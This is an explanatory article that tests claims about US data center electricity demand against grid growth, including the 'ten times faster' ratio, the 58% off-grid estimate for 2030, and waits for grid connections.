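The "ten times" in the headlines is 19 divided by 2, or 9.5, rounded up. Howden presumably rounded both growth rates to whole numbers, and that rounding alone means the ratio could be anywhere from about 7 (18.5 ÷ 2.5) to 13 (19.5 ÷ 1.5). EIA's figures give grid growth of 1.8% a year, which puts the ratio between 10 and 11.

A ratio of growth rates is easy to confuse with a ratio of sizes or of yearly additions, but the three are very different for data centers and the grid. The table uses rounded 2025 figures of 65 GW for data centers, from the 451 Research count, and 1,300 GW for the grid, from EIA's total.

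| | Data centers | Grid | Data centers ÷ grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | 19% a year | 2% a year | 9.5 |
| Size in 2025 | 65 GW | 1,300 GW | 0.05 |
| Yearly addition | 12 GW | 26 GW | 0.48 |

Data center power grows almost ten times as fast as the grid, but from a base one twentieth the size, so it adds about half as many gigawatts a year.

"Ten times faster" doesn't mean that data centers grew ten times as much, either. Over 25 years, growth of 19% a year multiplies a quantity by 77, and growth of 2% multiplies it by 1.6. But the grid has gained more gigawatts since 2000. It has gained 467.5 GW, while data centers have gained about 64 GW if they started from the 0.83 GW that Howden's rate implies for that year.

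### How a growth rate became a shortage

The summary of Lisay's article describes data center demand as "outpacing grid growth tenfold", which is correct for percentage growth, but the article's headline leaves out "growth". TechRadar went further on the same day, reporting that demand "currently outstrips supply by ten times", and then repeated the claim with "current capacity" in place of "supply".

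This treats a ratio of growth rates as a ratio of sizes, which gives impossible results. If "capacity" means the grid's capacity, data centers would need 13,000 GW. If it means the power data centers already receive, they would need 650 GW, more than the 505 GW that all US power plants produced on average in 2025. A shortage that large would already have ended the AI boom, yet the article warns only that the boom could collapse by 2030.

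Arshad keeps the comparison to growth, writing that data center power use is growing ten times faster than the system that supplies it.

### When would data centers add more than the grid?

At 19% a year, data center power doubles in about 4 years. At 2% a year, grid capacity takes 35. Data centers' yearly additions would therefore overtake the grid's fairly soon if both rates held. Let *t* be the number of years after the first year's additions of 12.35 GW and 26 GW. The two are equal when

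65 × 0.19 × 1.19^*t* = 1,300 × 0.02 × 1.02^*t*

Dividing both sides by 12.35 and by 1.02^*t* gives

(1.19 ÷ 1.02)^*t* = 26 ÷ 12.35 = 2.105

and taking logarithms gives

*t* = ln 2.105 ÷ ln 1.167 ≈ 4.8 years

If the first additions are those of 2026, data centers would first add more than the grid in 2031.

| Year | Added by data centers (GW) | Added by the grid (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 12.4 | 26.0 |
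| 2027 | 14.7 | 26.5 |
| 2028 | 17.5 | 27.1 |
| 2029 | 20.8 | 27.6 |
| 2030 | 24.8 | 28.1 |
| 2031 | 29.5 | 28.7 |

Even then, data centers would take only about an eighth of grid capacity.

The date depends heavily on the growth rates. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) updated Berkeley Lab's earlier estimates. They found that data centers' energy use grew 14% from 2023 to 2024, and they project growth of 22% for 2025 and 29% for 2026. These rates are for energy, not power, and exclude cryptocurrency mining, so applying them to the 65 GW is only a rough test. The table below uses 14% and 29% as the lower and higher rates. It also includes a grid growing at 4% a year, close to the US grid's growth in 2025.

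| Data center growth | Years until additions are equal, grid at 2% | Years until additions are equal, grid at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 9.4 | 19.0 |
| 19% | 4.8 | 10.7 |
| 29% | 1.4 | 4.7 |

Data centers could first add more than the grid as early as 2028 or as late as 2045. Using the two most recent rates, 29% and 4%, also happens to give about five years.

The 2% column probably understates current grid growth. Developers added 53 GW in 2025 by EIA's count, before subtracting plants that closed. They opened 368 more plants from January to June 2026, according to Inside Climate News' *So Much Solar*. The solar, battery, onshore wind and gas projects among them totaled nearly 28 GW, which is more in six months than 2% growth would add in a year.

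The gigawatts on the two sides aren't equivalent, though. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use around half of their connection capacity on average, but note that the evidence is thin. If the 65 GW measures connection capacity, the 12 GW that data centers add in a year would draw about 6 GW on average. New grid capacity, which is mostly solar and batteries, produces an even smaller share of its maximum. At 2025 capacity factors, 26 GW of new capacity in the mix that opened in early 2026 would produce about 5.4 GW on average.

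Measured by energy, data centers growing at 19% would already add slightly more demand than a grid growing at 2% would add supply. The actual grid still added more than data centers did in 2025, when it gained about 50 GW of capacity, enough to produce more than 10 GW on average in the same mix. Existing gas and coal plants can also run for more hours.

### High percentages from a small base

Skeptics can fairly object that a high percentage growth rate is easier to reach from a small base. At Howden's rate, data centers added 0.16 GW in the first year after 2000, about the output of one modest gas plant. A grid growing at 2% added 16 GW in the same year. Data centers were growing "ten times faster" then too, though the grid added a hundred times as many gigawatts.

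State forecasts show the same effect. S&P Global reported that 451 Research expected data center demand in Indiana to more than double in 2026, but only to 1.6 GW. Virginia's demand was forecast to grow by 27.7%, which would add 3.6 GW, more than twice Indiana's forecast total.

High growth rates also rarely last. Data center energy use rose by nearly 90% from 2000 to 2005, according to Berkeley Lab's earlier estimates. Someone who extended that trend would have expected use to triple from 2005 to 2014, but it rose by only about 29%. Extending Howden's rates gives an absurd result. By about 2045, data centers would need some 1,900 GW, the full output of every power plant on the grid, which would leave nothing for homes and factories.

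The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organization that publishes energy statistics and forecasts, expects growth in data centers' electricity use to slow somewhat worldwide. According to its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, this use grew 17% in 2025 and will roughly double by 2030, which is 14% a year. The agency thinks shortages of chips, electrical equipment and grid connections have made faster growth in the next few years less likely. If so, the grid's slow growth is one reason data centers' power use won't keep growing at 19% a year.

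US forecasts give less reason to expect a slowdown. Smith and colleagues project growth of about 21% a year from 2026 to 2030, based mainly on expected shipments of servers and AI chips. They did not model limits on grid power, so their projection is closer to what the industry would use if it could get the electricity. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 451 Research raised its forecast of the grid power data centers will need in 2030 from 117.1 GW to 183.2 GW. Chris Taylor, who runs the battery developer GridStor, told S&P Global that he would bet on a lower figure, but that even the lowest estimates were "shockingly large".

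Data centers are also no longer a small part of US electricity use. Smith and colleagues estimate that they used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the total. From a base of 65 GW, growth at half Howden's rate would add about 6 GW in a year, roughly forty times what the full rate added at the start of the period. The small starting base explains much of the high average growth since 2000, but it is a weak reason to dismiss current growth.

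### Everyone else needs power too

Comparing data centers' additions with the whole grid's makes the grid look better able to meet demand than it is, because data centers can't have all the new capacity. Smith and colleagues compared their projection with demand forecasts from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability. By those figures, all other customers would use 926 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024, an increase of 24%, and data centers would account for a third of total growth. The IEA puts their share at almost half.

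The forecasts disagree much more about the total. The NERC figures imply that US electricity use will grow by about 5% a year, whereas IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* projects close to 2% a year to 2030. The lower figure looks more plausible because it is closer to EIA's forecasts for 2026 and 2027, and because Das and colleagues found that utilities have usually forecast too much growth. Smith and colleagues also had to assume that NERC counts data centers in the same way they do. If it doesn't, some of the 926 TWh may actually be data center demand.

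In both cases, other customers account for at least half of the growth. If they also took half of the grid's 26 GW, data centers would have 13 GW of new capacity to meet 12 GW of new demand. If other customers took two thirds, data centers would have only about 9 GW. This split is crude, but it suggests that data centers could outgrow their share of new capacity years before their added demand exceeds all the capacity the grid adds.

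### Crowded regions

National totals also don't show whether new power plants and new data centers are in the same places. According to 451 Research, Virginia and Texas together had more than a third of the country's data center power in 2025. Northern Virginia has the largest concentration of data centers in the world.

About half of the generating capacity that opened in the first half of 2026 was in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, Inside Climate News reports. Virginia is in a different grid region, PJM, which covers parts of the Mid-Atlantic, the Midwest and the South. The largest plant to open in PJM in those months was a 900-megawatt gas plant in Ohio, which could supply a quarter of the 3,600 megawatts that 451 Research expected Virginia's data centers alone to add during the year.

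Developers in Texas opened about 6.5 GW of batteries, solar and gas in six months, compared with forecast data center growth of 3.6 GW for all of 2026. But nearly half of the 6.5 GW was batteries, which have to charge from other plants.

Texas has far more data centers waiting to connect than it can serve soon. Walton (2026) reported in *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* that requests from large customers reached 438 GW in June, almost 90% of it for data centers. By August the estimate was 474 GW, more than a third of the capacity of all US power plants. Walton (2026) reported in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* that the governor then called for an audit of the data centers in the queue, and the grid operator delayed its first round of reviews. These requests are a poor forecast of demand because developers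 will never build many of the projects. 451 Research expected Texas data centers to need 13.5 GW in 2026, less than 3% of the August total.

Prices are better evidence of local strain because they reflect data centers that are already running. In a study reported by Arshad, Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated that data centers raised wholesale electricity prices in 2025 by almost 17% around Dallas–Fort Worth and nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area. Both increases are large for an industry that takes about 5% of national grid capacity. The effect depends on a region's spare supply. The IEA notes that where there is plenty, new demand can lower prices by making fuller use of existing plants and power lines.

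## Would data centers need 58% of their power from off the grid by 2030?

Howden also used its comparison to make an estimate for 2030. As Arshad reports it, data centers took about 5% of US grid capacity in 2025. To hold that share through 2030 "at current growth rates", they would have to get up to 58% of their power, roughly 110 GW, from outside the public grid. In practice, that mostly means gas plants beside the data centers. Howden considers this level unlikely, but the article doesn't give its reasons.

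The 58% is a hypothetical figure, not a forecast. It is the share of their power that data centers would have to get from off the grid by 2030 if they kept growing at the current pace and never got more than a twentieth of the grid's capacity.

### Where the 58% comes from

The calculation behind such an estimate is short. Let *D* be data centers' power in the first year, *d* the yearly growth of their demand, *g* the yearly growth of the grid, and *n* the number of years. Demand grows to *D* × (1 + *d*)^*n*. If data centers keep the same share of the grid, the power they take from it grows only as fast as the grid does, to *D* × (1 + *g*)^*n*. The rest has to come from off the grid, so

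off-grid share = 1 − ((1 + *g*) ÷ (1 + *d*))^*n*

*D* cancels out, so the percentage would be the same if data centers had started at 1% or 20% of grid capacity. The 5% is needed only to convert the percentage into gigawatts.

With Howden's two averages and the five years from 2025 to 2030, the formula gives

1 − (1.02 ÷ 1.19)^5 = 1 − 0.463 ≈ 54%

Data center demand growing 19% a year from 65 GW would reach 155 GW by 2030. The grid would supply 72 GW of that, leaving 83 GW to come from off the grid, well short of 110 GW.

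Rounding in the growth rates can't explain the 58% figure. The most favorable unrounded rates, 19.5% for data centers and 1.5% for the grid, give 56%. Six years of growth at 19% and 2% gives 60%, which is too high.

If data centers grow by 19% a year and the grid doesn't grow at all, instead of growing by 2% a year, the off-grid share in 2030 is 58.1%. But the off-grid power would be only about 90 GW. To reach 110 GW, data centers would have had to start from 79 GW in 2025, or 6% of grid capacity, whereas Howden is reported to have said 5%.

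The other approach is to work backward from the published figures. If 110 GW is 58% of data centers' power in 2030, the total is about 190 GW, and the grid supplies 80 GW of it. Data centers' total power would have to grow about 24% a year to go from 65 GW to 190 GW in five years. The part supplied by the grid would have to grow about 4% a year to go from 65 GW to 80 GW, which is also the grid's own growth rate if data centers' share of grid power stays the same.

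This pair of growth rates is believable because both rates are close to recent data. The fit to the two published numbers is not evidence by itself, since some pair of rates will always fit. 451 Research's count of data center power grew 25% in 2025, and its forecast of 183.2 GW for 2030 implies growth of 23% a year. US capacity grew 4.1% in 2025, according to EIA. "Current growth rates" therefore probably means recent or forecast rates, not the averages since 2000, although this is an inference from the arithmetic. Readers of the Fortune article could easily think it means those averages, because the article gives the 19% and 2% shortly before the estimate and gives no other growth rates for power.

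The grid's growth rate is less certain than the growth rate of demand. If "roughly 110" means between 105 and 115 GW, demand still grows 23% to 25% a year, but grid growth could be 3% to 5%. The projection still seems to assume that the grid grows about twice as fast as the headline rate of 2% a year. Data centers would then be growing six times as fast as the grid, rather than ten times as fast.

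### Why would the share stay at 5%?

The estimate assumes that data centers' share of grid capacity will stay at 5%, though no engineering or legal limit keeps it there. The share was about 2% in 2020, judging by the 451 Research and EIA figures, so it more than doubled in five years. It has to rise whenever data centers take all their power from the grid and grow faster than the grid does, as Howden found they had been doing since 2000.

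The table shows how much the result depends on that choice. The first set of results uses the growth rates implied by Howden's published figures, and the second uses Howden's averages since 2000.

| Data centers' share of grid capacity in 2030 | Off-grid power at 24% and 4% growth | Off-grid power at 19% and 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 110 GW (58%) | 83 GW (54%) |
| 8% | 62 GW (33%) | 40 GW (26%) |
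| 10% | 30 GW (16%) | 12 GW (7%) |

At a share of about 12% in the first case, or 11% in the second, data centers would need no off-grid power at all.

A fixed share also means that data centers get only 5% of whatever capacity the grid adds. At 4% growth, the grid would gain a little under 300 GW by 2030, and data centers would get about 15 GW. That is very little, given that data centers account for a third to a half of the expected growth in US electricity use. If they got a third of the new capacity, their share of the whole grid would rise to about 10%.

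The share could rise more slowly than that. Most of the new capacity is solar and batteries, which planners can't fully count on when demand is highest, and much of it is far from the largest clusters of data centers. A region may also refuse to connect more of them. These limits vary from place to place, though, and none of them implies 5% in particular. The figure is still useful for testing how exposed the industry would be if the grid stopped accommodating its growth, a test that an insurer might well want.

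### How 190 GW compares with other forecasts

The implied total of 190 GW is close to 451 Research's 183.2 GW, and Howden may have used that forecast or a version of it. If so, the estimate is odd, because 451 Research was forecasting the power data centers will need from the grid. Its figure would be about 11% of a grid that had grown by 4% a year, so taken literally, the forecast already implies that data centers' share of the grid will more than double.

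Other forecasts are lower, but they use different units and cover different things. S&P Global (2026), reporting on a June webinar, said US data center capacity was 62.2 GW in March 2026 and would reach 151.7 GW by 2030. One of the speakers was a 451 Research analyst, so two forecasts from the same organization, made two months apart, differ by more than 30 GW. They may be based on different definitions of capacity, since the March figure is also slightly below the 64.4 GW that 451 Research gave for 2025.

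Forecasts of energy use must be converted before they can be compared with these. The consulting firm Bain expects US data centers to use 409 TWh in 2030, an average draw of 47 GW. Smith and colleagues' growth rates give about 650 TWh, or 74 GW. To convert in the other direction, the table uses Smith and colleagues' rough estimate that data centers draw half of their connection capacity on average.

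| Forecast for 2030 | What it covers | Published or implied figure | Average draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howden | US, probably connection capacity | 190 GW | 95 GW at half use |
| 451 Research | US, power needed from the grid | 183.2 GW | 92 GW at half use |
| S&P Global, June 2026 | US capacity | 151.7 GW | 76 GW at half use |
| S&P Global, annual report | US energy use | 728 TWh | 83 GW |
| Smith and colleagues | US energy use, without crypto mining | about 650 TWh | 74 GW |
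| Bain | US energy use | 409 TWh | 47 GW |

Howden's total is the highest in the table, and the assumption that data centers use half their capacity may be too low. Comparing S&P Global's energy figure for 2025 with 451 Research's power figure for that year suggests that data centers used about 65% of their capacity. At that rate, Howden's 190 GW would mean an average draw of more than 120 GW. But S&P Global's 728 TWh dates from before 451 Research raised its power forecast in 2026, so a newer edition might be higher.

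The IEA's forecast is much harder to reconcile with 190 GW. The IEA expects data centers worldwide to use 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. By November, its Stated Policies Scenario, which assumes the policies governments have already adopted or announced, put the 2030 figure at roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Running at half capacity, Howden's 190 GW would use about 830 TWh a year in the United States alone. That would leave very little for the rest of the world, even though S&P Global put China's data center capacity at 34 GW in March 2026, more than half the US figure.

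Some of the disagreement is about how much electricity data centers use today. 451 Research's *Power scarcity for US data centers requires creative thinking, off-grid solutions* (2025), which the turbine maker GE Vernova commissioned, forecasts that world demand will grow by 1,084 TWh from 2025 to 2030, at 13% a year. These figures imply a starting level of nearly 1,300 TWh, more than two and a half times the IEA's estimate for the same year. 451 Research's forecast therefore ends higher than the IEA's, even though the IEA's growth rate is slightly faster, at 14% a year.

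Forecasts for 2035 show a similar spread. *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), by the energy research firm BloombergNEF, forecasts that world data center demand will quadruple by 2035, to 7% of all electricity use. An earlier BloombergNEF outlook put US demand at 106 GW in 2035, according to Briefly's *US data center power demand forecast to hit 106GW by 2035*. If that is connection capacity, it is a little over half of what Howden's figures imply for 2030. If it is average draw, the two are close in size, but BloombergNEF expects data centers to reach that level about five years later.

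### Could data centers supply 110 GW themselves?

Data centers would add about 125 GW of demand between 2025 and 2030 on Howden's figures. If 110 GW came from off the grid, that would be 88% of the new demand. Analysts at the S&P Global webinar expected on-site generation to meet about a quarter of new demand by 2030. That would be about 31 GW, or 16% of the 190 GW total, which happens to match the result for a 10% share of grid capacity in the table above.

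Developers have announced far more than 31 GW of generating capacity beside data centers. S&P Global counted proposed projects totaling up to 180 GW, but expected only about 50 GW of it in the next five years. The Dutch bank Rabobank puts the proposals at more than 130 GW.

These figures are for the capacity of the power plants. A data center can't use all of its plant's capacity, because it needs spare generators to cover failures, maintenance, and sudden jumps in the computers' demand. The IEA calculates that a reliable on-site gas supply has to be 30% to 70% larger than the demand it serves. On that basis, S&P Global's 50 GW would serve between 29 and 38 GW of demand, which agrees well with S&P Global's estimate of a quarter.

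By the same rule, meeting Howden's estimate of 110 GW of demand with on-site gas would take between 143 and 187 GW of power plants. US gas plants had a total capacity of 512 GW in 2025, so developers would have to add more than a quarter of that in five years, during a worldwide shortage of gas turbines.

Data centers are nowhere near that pace. The IEA found from satellite images that about a fifth of the on-site gas projects planned for US data centers had begun clearing land or building. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of the agency's work, gives 5.6 GW under construction out of 70 GW proposed. The agency expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States, but stresses how uncertain this is.

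The most optimistic estimate comes from Bloom Energy, which sells fuel cells for on-site power and so has an interest in data centers leaving the grid. It surveyed data center decision-makers and suggested that a third of US sites could be fully self-powered by 2030, as Sustainability Online's *A third of US data centres could be off-grid by 2030* reports. Those sites could use more than a third of the power if the largest ones are the most likely to leave the grid. But the estimate is only of what could happen, and the people surveyed may have described plans they will later drop.

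If data centers were limited to 5% of the grid and could build only enough on-site power for 31 GW of demand, they would grow 11% a year and reach about 111 GW instead of 190 GW. Howden's estimate doesn't account for this because it assumes demand doesn't depend on how much power is available. Without enough power from the grid or on site, developers would have to build fewer data centers, or build them elsewhere or later.

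### Do forecasts run too high?

Howden's estimate depends as much on demand in 2030 as on the grid, and many people who work with data center forecasts think those forecasts are inflated, mainly because developers ask several utilities to power the same project. A company that wants one 500-megawatt data center may ask five utilities in different states to see which can connect it soonest. Together, the utilities then record 2,500 megawatts of demand, at least 2,000 of which will never appear. Other requests come from speculators who have land but no customer, and hope to sell the site once it has a promise of power.

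Nobody knows how much of the total is like this. The financial services firm Marex (2026) describes a significant share of announced capacity as "bragawatts", meaning it is inflated or postponed. Rystad Energy, a research firm, expects developers to have built less than half of the announced pipeline by 2035.

These estimates are weaker evidence about the 190 GW than they may seem, because doubtful projects undermine a forecast only if it includes too many of them. Developers could abandon half of the 474 GW requested in Texas alone, and the remainder would still exceed Howden's total for the whole country.

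Utilities may be overestimating data center demand. Ben Levitt of S&P Global said at a webinar that they expect about 700 TWh of new demand in the next five years, and that their plans for new power plants use this figure rather than the longer list of inquiries. S&P Global's annual report forecasts that US data centers will add about half as much, 362 TWh, from 2025 to 2030, and Rabobank expects roughly 300 TWh. Levitt also said that demand expectations had risen by an average of about 30% per quarter since early 2024. At that pace they would grow eightfold in two years, and actual use has grown far more slowly.

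The consulting firm London Economics checked the forecasts against the supply of chips in a 2025 study for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group that has opposed utilities' plans for new gas plants. It found that the forecast growth in US data centers by 2030 would require about 90% of the world's new chip supply, although the United States accounts for less than half of the market. This kind of test is good because it doesn't rely on guesses about which projects are real, since a data center without chips uses hardly any power, however much its developer has requested. Its weak point is the estimate of future chip production, because manufacturers can increase their output. But they haven't yet caught up with demand, and the IEA expects a shortage of the memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027.

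Forecasters who specialize in data centers have lately been raising their forecasts, although utilities may have overestimated demand for most of the past two decades, as Das and colleagues found. 451 Research raised its 2030 forecast by more than half between June 2025 and April 2026, and its June 2025 forecast for the end of that year was about 6 GW too low. BloombergNEF's forecast of 106 GW for 2035 was 36% higher than its forecast seven months earlier.

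Upward revisions don't prove that demand will arrive, since the same announcements could be raising every forecast. The IEA's central projection is more reassuring because it has barely changed since 2025, and actual growth that year, 17% worldwide, was in line with it. The IEA projects that data centers' energy use will double by 2030, whereas Howden's figures imply that US data center power will nearly triple.

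A total of 190 GW is therefore possible but looks high. A lower total would reduce the off-grid estimate by a larger percentage, because the whole reduction would come from off-grid power. If the total were S&P Global's 152 GW and the grid still grew by 4% a year, data centers limited to a 5% share of the grid would need 72 GW from off the grid. With an 8% share they would need 24 GW, and with a 10% share the grid could supply all 152 GW.

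## Why can a data center be ready years before its grid power?

A developer can build a data center in one to three years, but the grid infrastructure to power it may take five to 15, according to *Why some data centers wait years for electricity* (Mercer, 2026). Rob Gramlich described this "mismatch in timing" to Fortune in September 2026.

In *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that Gramlich traces the utilities' lack of practice to the 1980s and 1990s, when they expanded the grid so much that they had spare capacity once growth slowed. More recently, electric cars, electric heating, new factories and data centers have raised demand at once. He attributes about half of the growth to data centers, much as the IEA does.

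The lack of practice probably matters more for power lines and substations than for power plants. The additions of 2025 show that American companies can still build power plants. Private developers are developing 88% of the large power projects now in progress, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). Utilities and grid operators still have to study a large new customer and extend the network to reach it.

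When the grid can't fully supply a new data center, the usual result is a wait for power rather than a blackout. Gramlich told Osmonbekov that utilities generally don't connect customers they can't serve reliably. A data center may wait years for full service, or accept a connection that the utility can interrupt when the grid is short of power.

### Why equal growth rates wouldn't help

How long a data center waits for grid power depends on lead times, the time between ordering something and being able to use it. Suppose data centers and the grid in one region both grow by 5% a year, but a developer needs two years to build a data center and the utility needs six years to build its power line. If both start on the same day, the data center is finished four years before it has power. The same happens with the next one, even though the growth rates are equal. If the utility had forecast the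 demand and started four years earlier, there would be no wait.

Let *G* be the time the grid work takes, *B* the time the developer needs to build, and *H* the head start the utility gives itself. Then

wait = *G* − *H* − *B*

or zero if the result is negative. Growth rates don't appear in the formula.

Utilities used to find it much easier to start building before demand arrived. The Belfer Center's *Project on Grid Integration* describes demand as gradual, varied and fairly predictable for decades. Even when demand grew quickly after 1950, it came from millions of households, so a utility could forecast the total correctly even if it misjudged any one street. A single data center campus is much harder to forecast. The one that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abilene, Texas, will draw 1.2 GW at its peak, as much as 313,000 typical family homes, and the developers could have chosen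 another state.

Starting early is also risky for utilities. They recover the cost of lines and plants over decades, so if a large customer leaves unexpectedly, the mistake can be expensive or impossible to undo, as a guest of the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy at the University of Pennsylvania pointed out. Kathryn Burke, who leads US specialty energy and power growth at the insurance broker Marsh, told Osmonbekov that utilities now ask developers for more money in case their projects fall through.

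Data center growth matters indirectly, because it uses up spare grid capacity and lengthens the queue. In *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, Lovely (2026) reports that the wait for power rose from 12–18 months in 2022 to four years or more, as projects became much larger and requests overwhelmed grid operators. Howden's 19% growth rate may help explain why waits got longer, but it doesn't measure how long they are.

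### From land purchase to finished data center

Estimates of how long a data center takes range from under a year to more than four, mostly because they use different start and end points. The Kleinman Center's guest said a developer can build one in less than a year. Sightline Climate (2026), which sells data on energy projects, puts typical construction at 12 to 18 months. Lovely gives 18 to 24 months for the shell alone. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, count from the purchase of the land and say delivery can take more than four years.

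Once a developer has land and permits, it can put up a building's shell quickly, but fitting out the inside takes longer. DataOne, which is building a 300 MW campus in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius, planned to deliver the first 50 MW in four months by using prefabricated parts. Knuhtsen and colleagues followed the site in satellite images. The shell went up very fast, but some suppliers delivered late, and in mid-December 2025 workers were still installing the cooling units for half of the building. They estimate that the 50 MW took 10 to 11 months, which they still consider very fast for the industry.

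Some equipment takes longer to arrive than the building takes to construct. Cummins, which makes generators, gives lead times of 12 to 36 months for transformers, generators, cooling systems and switchgear (which switches and protects electrical circuits) in *Market trends shaping data center strategy in the age of AI* (2026). According to Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026), developers now order power equipment years before a project has a customer or final approval, so the wait overlaps with other work.

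The mismatch looks smaller when the count starts at the land purchase. The press usually compares construction time alone with the whole wait for grid power, which can begin long before construction starts. A developer that applies for power when it buys the land may get through much of the wait during permitting and design. But some of the four years may be time spent waiting for power, so the figure doesn't show that the two schedules match.

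### From connection request to full power

According to Works in Progress, the process of connecting to the grid begins with studies. Engineers model the grid at peak demand with the new customer connected, look for equipment that would overload, and estimate the cost of upgrades. If the customer decides to continue, the engineers design the physical connection and quote a price for that too. The utility starts the upgrades only after the customer signs an agreement.

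Grid operators generally process requests in the order they arrive, including requests for projects that will never be built. When a developer withdraws, the upgrades its project required may not get built, and engineers may have to redo the studies for projects later in the queue. After one such restudy, the upgrade costs for a 242 MW wind project that was already operating rose from $33.5 million to $99 million.

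Works in Progress gives detailed waiting times only for power plants, which have a separate queue with a similar process. For agreements signed in 2023, the median wait from request to agreement was 34 months. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests submitted since 2000.

The upgrades need equipment that is in short supply. Large power transformers, which lower the voltage of long-distance lines to a level that customers can use, take an average of 128 weeks to arrive, or about two and a half years, according to a Wood Mackenzie survey reported by Global Data Center Hub. The largest units, which connect power plants to the grid, take 144 weeks. Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up* gives a range of one to three years, and Lovely's article gives two to four. A single part can delay a transformer. Knuhtsen and colleagues found suppliers quoting three to five years for one kind of bushing,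 an insulated fitting. Manufacturers are expanding, but a new factory can take two to three years.

If existing lines can't carry the extra power, the utility also has to secure a route across many properties and build a new line. Mercer's upper figure of 15 years probably reflects this kind of work. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* also warns that new energy infrastructure could take a decade.

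Existing power plants can often run for more hours, so not every data center needs a new one. When a new plant is needed, it must also wait for a grid connection. Projects that opened in 2025 took a median of five years to go from requesting a connection to starting commercial operation, according to Berkeley Lab research that Osmonbekov cites. In 2005 the median was less than 20 months. Lovely reports that 2,060 GW of generation and storage was waiting to connect at the end of 2025 and calls this more than twice the country's installed capacity, but it is about 1.6 times EIA's total for installed capacity.

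A gas plant also needs a turbine. The law firm Foley & Lardner puts the wait for a large one at two to four years, and the National Insulation Association's *AI Data Center Boom Poses Challenges for Power Generation* mentions waits of up to seven years in some cases. S&P Global found that most of the new gas capacity in PJM's fast-track program would not be in service before 2029. S&P Global also expects the national power shortage to be worst through 2028 and 2029.

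### A timeline for a 500 MW campus

The timeline below is hypothetical. In month 0, a developer starts buying land for a 500 MW campus and applies to the utility for power. The grid can supply 200 MW once the utility has built a substation, but the other 300 MW requires a new power line and a new gas plant. The utility orders transformers only after the developer signs the connection agreement. Work on the gas plant starts in month 12, when the first grid study shows that the region will be short of power.

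| Step | Start (month) | End (month) | Basis for the duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | 0 | 12 | Assumption |
| Data center equipment | 6 | 30 | Middle of the range from Cummins |
| Construction and fitting out | 12 | 36 | Upper figure for a shell from Lovely |
| Grid studies and agreement | 0 | 18 | Assumption, about half the median for power plants |
| Transformers | 18 | 48 | Average from Global Data Center Hub, rounded up |
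| Substation completed and tested | 48 | 54 | Assumption |
| New gas plant | 12 | 72 | Median for power projects from Osmonbekov |
| New power line | 18 | 78 | Lower figure for grid infrastructure from Mercer |

The campus is ready in month 36 but sits idle for 18 months, until it gets its first 200 MW in month 54. It gets the full 500 MW in month 78, 42 months after it was ready.

The slowest step sets the date for full power, so speeding up the others may not bring that date forward. If the utility had ordered the transformers in month 0, the first 200 MW would have arrived in month 36, just as the campus was ready, but full power would still have had to wait for the line until month 78. If the developer had needed four years instead of three, the idle period would have shrunk to six months and the time without full power to 30, but only because the campus would have been finished a year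 later.

A careful developer wouldn't leave a finished campus waiting for three and a half years. It could build in phases, or start construction in month 54 and finish in month 78, though the last computers wouldn't start any sooner. Lovely advises contractors to confirm a signed power commitment and a delivery date before construction. Much of the mismatch therefore leads developers to start data centers later or build them elsewhere, which is harder to notice than an empty building. Still, Fortune (2025) reported on empty data centers in Santa Clara, California, that couldn't come online because of limits on power.

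### Does waiting for power add 72 months?

According to the summary of Lisay's article on Howden's analysis, the delay is much longer, with power constraints "adding up to 72 months to data center build times". "Adding" suggests that this time comes on top of normal construction, in which case a two-year project could take up to eight years. The summary doesn't define the starting point or name the markets where this happens.

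Howden's 72-month figure can be derived from Rabobank's ranges of 36 to 84 months for a grid connection and 12 to 24 months for construction. Subtracting the shortest construction time from the longest wait for a connection gives 72 months. Subtracting the longest construction time from the shortest wait gives 12 months, and using the midpoints gives 42, as in the timeline above. Howden may have calculated its figure differently, but 72 months is the longest gap that Rabobank's ranges allow.

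The 72-month figure was circulating online before Howden's report, as the top of a range. TinyFish, a technology vendor, wrote that power constraints extend construction by 24 to 72 months "in key markets". EnkiAI's *Data Center Grid Constraint, $130 B in Canceled Projects* applied the range to the time a grid connection takes. Both sources are weak, and they use the range to measure different things, but neither presents 72 months as typical.

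The *2026 Global Data Center Outlook*, by the commercial property firm JLL, is a better guide to the usual wait. It puts the average total wait for a grid connection in the main data center markets at more than four years. Subtracting 18 to 24 months of construction from four years leaves 24 to 30 months of added time, less than half of 72 months. The average covers markets around the world, although Lovely presents it as a US national figure. The average also leaves out smaller markets, where power may be available sooner.

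In a Bloom Energy survey, utilities estimated that they would deliver power about two years later than the largest technology companies expect, Energy Central reports. Bloom has a commercial interest in that result, but the result agrees with JLL's average.

An added delay of 72 months is believable for some sites in the worst markets. Lovely gives an average wait of seven years for a 100 MW connection in Northern Virginia, which would add about five years to a two-year build. Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. For the main markets, an average added delay of two to three years is more realistic.

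### How many projects are late?

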